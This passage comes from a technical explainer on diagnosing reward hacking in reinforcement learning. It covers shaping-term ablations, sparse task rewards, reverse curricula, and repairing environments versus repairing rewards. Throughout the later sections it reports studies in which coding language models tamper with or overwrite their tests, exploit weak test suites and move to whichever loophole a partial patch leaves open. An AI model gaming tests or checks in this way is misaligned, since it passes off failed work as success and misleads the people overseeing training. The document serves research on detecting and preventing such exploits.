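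Without the four shaping terms, the model made far too many searches and its training collapsed, so Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Removing the terms had also removed the penalty for extra searches, and the task reward doesn't penalize searching. Verma also planned to drop the terms one at a time, but one run ran out of memory at step 618, another stopped at about step 250, and a third had not started, so the experiments don't identify a single term as the cause. As a fix, Verma scaled the shaping terms by the correctness of the answer, which reportedly stopped the exploit.

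### A faulty goal sensor

One exploit can also hide another. Suppose the four-cell world has a faulty goal sensor. From S the agent can now take a side step that triggers the sensor, so the task reward pays 1 and the episode ends, although the agent is nowhere near G. The returns from S are:

| Behaviour | With the 0.3 bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Loop around C | 1.58 | 0 |
| Side step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
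| Walk to G | 1.11 | 0.81 |

With the bonus, the agent loops and has no reason to take the side step. The designer correctly diagnoses a shaping artifact, removes the bonus and trains again. The new agent takes the side step, exploiting a flaw in the base objective that the looping had hidden.

The behaviour has changed completely. In the reward log, the return from F has dropped from 1.58 to 0, the return from R has risen from 0 to 1, and episodes now last one step. The success metric is zero in both runs because neither agent reaches G, so a designer who looked only at that metric would conclude that the bonus made no difference.

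Repairing the sensor first would be just as discouraging, because the agent would go on looping:

| | Bonus kept | Bonus removed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Loops | Takes the side step |
| Repaired sensor | Loops | Walks to G |

Adjusting the bonus can't solve both problems, because no bonus makes walking to G the only best choice. With a bonus of size b, walking to G earns b + 0.81, which is more than the side step earns only if b is above 0.19. But above 0.19, looping earns even more than walking to G. At exactly 0.19, all three behaviours earn 1.

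Granting the 0.3 bonus once per episode doesn't help enough either. The agent can enter C, return to S and take the side step on its third move, which earns 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11, the same as walking to G.

Comparing the saved loop with the intended walk would not have revealed the faulty sensor, because neither behaviour uses it. The designer would have found it by computing the best policy under R, but only if their model included the side step.

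*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes a similar hidden exploit in a language model that can answer with or without a written reasoning stage. A simple reward gives 2 for a correct answer without that stage and 1 for a correct answer with it, so a model can collect the higher reward by skipping the stage and reasoning at length in the answer. The full reward includes components to prevent this, and the model rarely did it. When the researchers removed those components, the behaviour became frequent. The incentive for the exploit therefore came from the part of the reward that remained, and the removed components had suppressed it.

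### What else changes when a term goes

**Reward scale.** *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that the term with the largest scale can dominate the standard deviation by which GRPO divides every advantage. Suppose the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an unrelated bonus has a standard deviation of 2. The total then has a standard deviation of 2.06, so when half the answers are correct, correctness adds 0.24 to the advantage of a correct answer. Without the bonus, it adds 1. Removing the bonus therefore makes the push towards correct answers about four times as strong, which may explain any improvement.

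To separate the two effects, the designer can run a control that randomly shuffles the bonus's values among the responses in each group. This roughly preserves the bonus's size and spread but breaks its link to behaviour. If the exploit disappears in the control too, the incentive was probably responsible.

Removing the shaping term F can also change what the agent explores. If the faulty sensor were at the end of a long corridor, a shaping bonus might be the only reason the agent ever got there. Removing the bonus would then make the false successes disappear, and the designer might wrongly blame F for a flaw in the base objective R. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study of a method for preventing reward hacking, similarly warns about its own short runs that an agent that "fails at everything has no opportunity to hack".

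Episode length affects how many episodes an agent gets in a given number of steps. At the episode lengths measured late in training, 4,000 steps gave Wheeler and Lofwall's cost-aware agents about 770 episodes and their shaped agents about 280. A shortage of episodes is unlikely to explain the shaped agents' collapse, because most had learned to solve problems before it happened. It could explain a failure in other experiments, so the designer should record both steps and episodes.

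**The result may hold for only one algorithm.** Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by how well agents trained on them did the task. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical order. For a smaller set of 107 rewards, the correlation between the rankings under two algorithms, PPO and DDQN, was −0.04. One reward gave an average score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with a third algorithm, A2C.

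An ablation of an algorithm can mislead if the designer tuned the reward to suit the complete algorithm. Removing a reward term carries the reverse risk. If the designer tuned the learning rate for R + F, an agent trained on R alone may do badly because that learning rate doesn't suit R. A fairer comparison gives each reward the same small tuning budget.

A small change to the training algorithm can make a reward term look useless. Liu and colleagues trained a model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. After training with ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format. When they left out the division by the standard deviation, the average over five runs was 0%. A designer who tested the format reward only without that division would conclude that it had no effect.

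Reward hacking also depends on the training data and the model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) started with a clean reward and added one known bias at a time. Models exploited biases towards certain words and towards self-praise on both datasets, but did not exploit a tone bias on one dataset or a format bias on the other. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave several models identical training and found that their rates of reward hacking varied substantially.

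Repeating only the most important comparison with a second algorithm, between the full reward and the reward without the suspected term, is usually enough. Repeating every run would double the compute used, which is already large. If removing the term stops the exploit under both algorithms, the designer has much better grounds for changing that term.

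## Testing whether the exploit survives on the sparse task reward

Removing all the shaping leaves only the task reward R, which is often sparse. If a new agent trained on R doesn't learn the exploit, the designer still has to check whether it learned the task or nothing.

An exploit can have a higher return under R than the intended behaviour, yet an agent trained on R may not learn it. Suppose the faulty goal sensor in the four-cell world fires only after a movement that an untrained agent makes about once in 100,000 steps. The false success still gives a return of 1, compared with 0.81 for walking to G, but most agents would find G within a few episodes and settle on walking there.

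To check whether the exploit would be rewarded under R, the designer can rescore saved episodes or, in a small model, compute the best policy. Neither requires training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) applies a similar check to software-repair tasks. A language model writes incorrect repairs, and the audit checks whether the task's tests accept them. On the 28 tasks where Sonnet 5.5 wrote an incorrect repair that the tests accepted, publicly submitted systems had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. The pass rate was higher for 130 of the 134 systems. This suggests that weak tests inflate scores, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from training on those tasks.

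### When the agent learns nothing

The most direct test is to train a new agent on R from the normal starting states. For a language model, the new agent is usually the checkpoint from before any training on the shaped reward.

An agent trained only on the sparse task reward may show no exploit because it never earned any reward. An agent moving at random along a corridor takes n² steps on average to reach a goal n cells from the closed end where it starts. That is 9 steps in the four-cell world and 10,000 when the goal is 100 cells away. If episodes last 150 steps, the agent will practically never reach the distant goal. It will also never loop, so a designer who looks only for the loop will think the problem is gone.

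*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) finds the same difficulty in a mathematical model where the agent must stop near a target. When the agent usually ends up far from the target, the sparse reward's contribution shrinks exponentially and learning slows greatly.

In language-model training with GRPO, learning can stop completely, because a group of identical rewards has no effect on the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this and gives the condition for learning from a right-or-wrong reward: a group must contain both successes and failures. If the model succeeds with probability p and each group has G responses, the chance of a mixed group is

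1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 16 responses and a success rate of 20%, 97% of groups are mixed. With a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% are.

In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model couldn't do the task, so every attempt in every group failed. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that one kind of sparse reward was enough to train a model on mazes, where the model already had a decent success rate, but gave little useful signal on two harder puzzles, where the model started near zero.

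A better algorithm may not help if the model never earns the sparse reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried four training methods, two of which give credit for individual steps, and the model never found a path with any of them. The step-level methods estimate a step's worth from how often later attempts succeed, so when every attempt fails, every step gets the same credit.

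The designer therefore has to read the return from R together with the success metric:

| Return from R | Success metric | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The agent learned the task and didn't exploit R in this run |
| Rises | Stays low | R pays for an exploit, because of a base flaw or an environment bug |
| Stays near zero | Stays low | The agent learned too little for the test to count |

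The sparse agents in Wheeler and Lofwall's code-repair experiment are a borderline case, since they solved most problems but had barely changed during training.

*Countdown-Code* measures the cheating rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise have a cheating rate of zero. A robotics designer can likewise measure the share of rewarded episodes that were exploits. If no episodes were rewarded, that share is undefined, and the run doesn't show whether the exploit survives.

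### Switching the shaping off partway

A designer with an exploiting agent can keep training it with F set to zero. This takes less training than starting again, and many training schedules already remove the shaping partway through. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) trains a robot arm on a dense reward for a set number of episodes and then switches to a sparse one. *CooT* (2025) describes gradually lowering the shaping weight in the cooking game Overcooked until only the sparse reward is left. *AtomicRL* (2026) also lowers the weight over time, because extra rewards that help early on may later dilute the reward for finishing.

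An agent can keep using an exploit that no longer earns reward. Suppose the bonus is set to zero for the agent that loops around C. The agent never reaches G, so every episode has a return of zero, no action looks better than any other, and the policy stays as it is. The designer sees the loop continue without any shaping and may wrongly conclude that R is at fault.

A little randomness in the policy will eventually get the agent out of the exploit, but it can take a long time. Suppose the agent turns back 99% of the time at C and also at D. In a 20-step episode, it has about nine chances to step forward twice in a row, and each chance has a 1 in 10,000 probability of success, so it will reach G about once in 1,100 episodes. A designer who watches 500 episodes will probably see no change.

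Agents with a critic may escape the loop sooner, for a reason that has little to do with R. The old critic still predicts 1.42 in future bonuses at C. When the loop returns nothing, turning back at C has an estimated advantage of −1.42, which pushes the policy away from the loop. This effect disappears once the critic learns to predict zero. If the agent hasn't found G by then, no learning signal favors one action over another.

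Continued training can work well if the agent still does the task some of the time. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to write programs, rewarding it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. At around step 180, when about 40% of its solutions exploited the tests, they copied the model and continued training each copy under a different reward. In the copy rewarded for passing a complete and reliable set of tests, exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while honest solutions recovered. The experiment had no shaping term, but it shows how quickly an exploit can fade when it is no longer rewarded and the agent has a rewarded alternative.

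Another copy received random rewards, and its rate of exploitation still fell to between 4% and 7%. An exploit can therefore disappear even when the reward doesn't favour anything better, so the designer should also check that success rises.

If the exploit continues and earns a high return from R, R rewards it. If it continues with no return from R, the run is inconclusive. If it disappears and the agent starts doing the task, the shaping was probably responsible.

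### Starting close to the goal

A third approach keeps R as it is and changes where episodes begin. In the four-cell world, an agent that starts at D and moves at random has a 50% chance of reaching G on its first step. Once it has learned that D is worth 1, it can start at C and learn that C is worth 0.9, and then start at S.

Unlike adding a shaping term, starting episodes in easier states doesn't change which behaviour is best under R, because the best policy takes the best action in every state, wherever the episode began.

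Popov and colleagues ran the model experiment for this approach on their Lego-stacking task. With a reward only for stacked bricks, they compared three sets of starting states:

| Where training episodes began | Result with the sparse reward alone |
|---|---|
| Both bricks on the table | No learning |
| Both on the table, or the first already in the gripper | No learning |
| Anywhere along a trained controller's path to a solution | Robust stacking for all seeds within a million steps |

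For the third set, they began each episode by running the trained controller for a random number of steps, up to the number a solution usually takes, and then the learning agent took over. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, but they tested the agents from the normal start with the full 150. A million steps amounts to less than an hour on 16 simulated robots.

The second row is surprising, because the arm could learn to stack from the sparse reward when every episode began with a brick in the gripper. The gap between the two kinds of start was apparently too large, so a designer who had tried only those two would have learned nothing about the reward.

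Popov and colleagues wanted to avoid designing shaping rewards rather than diagnose a fault, but they showed that the stacking reward can produce stacking on its own. This fits the view that the flipped brick came from a fault in the grasping term.

Recent methods need less help to learn from a sparse reward. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) trained agents on 14 simulated robot tasks, including stacking cubes, with a sparse reward and one demonstration per task. The agent first starts near the end of the demonstration, then from earlier points as it succeeds, and finally from the task's normal starting states. The average success rate approached 100% within an hour. Training with only the demonstration's states, without its actions, made little difference, so the demonstration can come from a different controller.

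Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the starting states and kept the reward and the learning algorithm fixed. They tested every agent from the normal start, on versions of the task it hadn't trained on. These are median success rates at the end of training:

| Task | Normal starts only | Easier starts in training |
|---|---|---|
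| Grid world with several rooms | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid world with a key and a door | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm lifting an object to a point in the air | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot arm picking up and placing an object | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Medium maze | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Large maze | 0.19 | 0.30 |

In the first and third rows, a designer who used only the normal start could not have reached a verdict on R. With easier starts, the agent learned the task perfectly from the same reward.

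A run of this kind can fail because of the schedule, so a failure doesn't show that R is bad. Aphale and Singh trained one agent on two robot tasks, pushing an object and placing one on a shelf. Success at the shelf task ended at zero when both tasks moved towards the normal start on one schedule, but reached 61% when each version of a task had its own schedule. Their method requires a simulator that can restore saved states, which limits its use on physical robots.

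Language-model trainers can use easier problems in place of closer starting states. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed graphs with five branches of five nodes into the training set in equal proportion. The model then learned to solve the ten-branch graphs with the same reward and algorithm that had failed before. Two other easy mixtures did not help with the hard graphs. Graphs with only two branches taught the model to explore two branches and give up, and graphs with very short branches taught it to look up the answer without searching.

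These methods can miss exploits. Demonstrations lead the agent towards the intended behaviour, so it may settle there without searching for anything else. The designer can correct for this by also starting some episodes partway through the exploit. If R rewards the exploit, the agent will have ample opportunity to learn it. If R doesn't, the agent should abandon the exploit for the behaviour it learned from the other starts.

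### Coding models that tamper with their tests

Some exploits survive without shaping because the task reward itself rewards them. Coding tasks provide the clearest recent examples. The designer wants correct programs, but R rewards passing tests, so a model that can alter the tests can earn the reward without writing a correct program.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, trained two language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models trained either with write access to the tests, as a misconfigured permission might give them, or without it. No prompt told them to use the access. After training, the researchers gave all the models access to measure how often they tampered with the tests, and withheld it to measure correct solutions.

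| Model | Access in training | Tampering | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The small reward for compiling is arguably a shaping term, but it can't explain the tampering, because an honest program that compiles earns it too. The incentive comes from the 3 points for passing. A correct solution and a tampered one both earn 3.5, so a model that could solve every problem would get the same R either way. But a model that solves 15.2% of problems honestly averages at most 0.5 + 3 × 0.152 = 0.96, and it would earn more than three times as much by tampering.

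Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of reward for honest solving drove models back to tampering. In all five seeds, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B first tried to tamper and mostly failed, then went back to trying to solve the problems, and then tampered successfully when honest solving earned too little. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still returned to tampering. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, both models returned to tampering sooner under tighter limits.

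Beigi and colleagues found the same gap between reward and success in their larger model. By the end of training it passed 86% of the flawed tests, but its score on the complete tests had dropped from a peak of 0.49 to 0.12. About 65% of its solutions were exploits.

This points to a base flaw, which no change to the shaping would repair.

### Repairing the environment and keeping the reward

The flaw might still be in the environment. In Wu and Tang's experiment, one could blame a reward based on tests the model can rewrite, or a permission the model should never have had. Dharna and colleagues distinguish reward flaws from environment flaws by how they are fixed. A flawed reward generally calls for changing what the agent is rewarded for, while a flawed environment usually calls for fixing a bug or enforcing a rule the designer left unstated.

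Their collection includes two exploits from one benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each learning agent controls one unit in a small battle. In one case, a shaping reward for damaging enemies led the agents to let enemy shields regenerate so they could damage the shields again. Training without the shaping reward would be a good test for that exploit, since prolonging the battle doesn't increase a reward for winning.

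The other exploit appeared in early experiments without shaping. The reward was rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had instead learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft's fairly competent built-in computer player then took over the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary rules to stop the built-in player from taking over. Dharna and colleagues note that the case would have counted as a reward problem if the researchers had added a penalty for the handover instead.

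To separate the two causes, the designer can repair the environment, leave the reward code unchanged and train a new agent. If the new agent does the task, the environment caused the exploit. If it finds the same exploit, R needs to change. Wu and Tang made a comparison of this kind, using the same reward formula with and without write access. Removing access nearly eliminated tampering, so fixing the permission is sufficient. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar control, a version of its coding environment with all the vulnerabilities patched.

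The result can differ for another exploit of the same reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied one set of programming tasks in which models could replace the tests and another in which they could earn full reward by satisfying only a few visible examples. Locking the test files would stop the first exploit but not the second, because a program written for the visible examples breaks no rule of the environment. To stop the second, the designer has to change R so that it also counts other tests.

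An incomplete repair can make R look flawed. Beigi and colleagues took their exploiting model and patched two of the three weaknesses in the tests. Within 60 steps the model had concentrated on whichever weakness remained, exploiting it in 49% to 61% of its solutions, depending on the weakness. A designer who believed the patch was complete might have blamed R, so it is important to check whether the agent is still using the same exploit or has found a different one.

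Continuing to train the old agent tests a repair more sensitively than training a new agent. Beigi and colleagues trained their model on the reliable tests for 80 steps, then returned it to the flawed ones. Exploitation passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps when they first trained the model. If a repair leaves part of the loophole open, an agent that has used it before will probably exploit it much sooner than a new agent would.

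Patching each visible symptom may not be enough either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated repeated attempts to close loopholes in systems of rules. Exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward function, because many patches blocked the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact.

### Why a clean run doesn't clear the task reward

If an agent trained on R alone succeeds at the task and shows no exploit, that is good evidence that the original exploit came from the shaping. It is weaker evidence that R has no flaws, because a longer run, another seed or a stronger agent might expose one.

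In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the model's score on the complete tests peaked near step 100, and frequent exploitation began around step 164. A designer who stopped at step 100 would have seen the model improve at programming and a reward that seemed to work.

An exploit may be detectable before it becomes frequent. Beigi and colleagues asked each checkpoint whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Among checkpoints that were exploiting the tests less than 5% of the time, those with the highest scores on these questions were exploiting the tests 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with the lowest. This doesn't help with a robot that can't answer questions, but for language models, high scores give the designer a reason to continue a run that has shown little exploitation so far.

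The timing of the exploit also varies from run to run. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs and noted the first step at which at least half of a model's solutions were exploits. When they used the median step from five runs to predict the median from five more runs with identical settings, the average error was 24%. Generating more solutions per problem could make exploits appear sooner, as expected if a rare exploit takes many attempts to find. Changing the order of the problems could delay them substantially. A clean run may therefore mean only that the chosen settings happened to delay the exploit past the end of training.

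A few clean runs on the sparse task reward can't rule out an exploit. If an exploit would emerge in 20% of runs within the training budget, five runs would all come out clean about a third of the time. After five clean runs, the true rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

Stronger agents don't always exploit more. Beigi and colleagues observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the flawed tests and how to satisfy them, which could make exploits easier to find. But *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long projects, finds that stronger models tend to have a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although none closes it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons, since the models also differ in training and other ways.

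These findings are compatible. A stronger agent may be better at finding exploits, but it is also better at the task, so it has less to gain from them. Wu and Tang's models tampered sooner when honest solutions earned them less. An agent that does well on easy problems may therefore start to exploit the same R on harder ones.

Searching for exploits directly can reveal some that ordinary training runs miss. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes screening a language model's coding environments for ways to earn reward without doing the task. The screening found many that had never appeared in training and that the existing clean-up procedures didn't cover.
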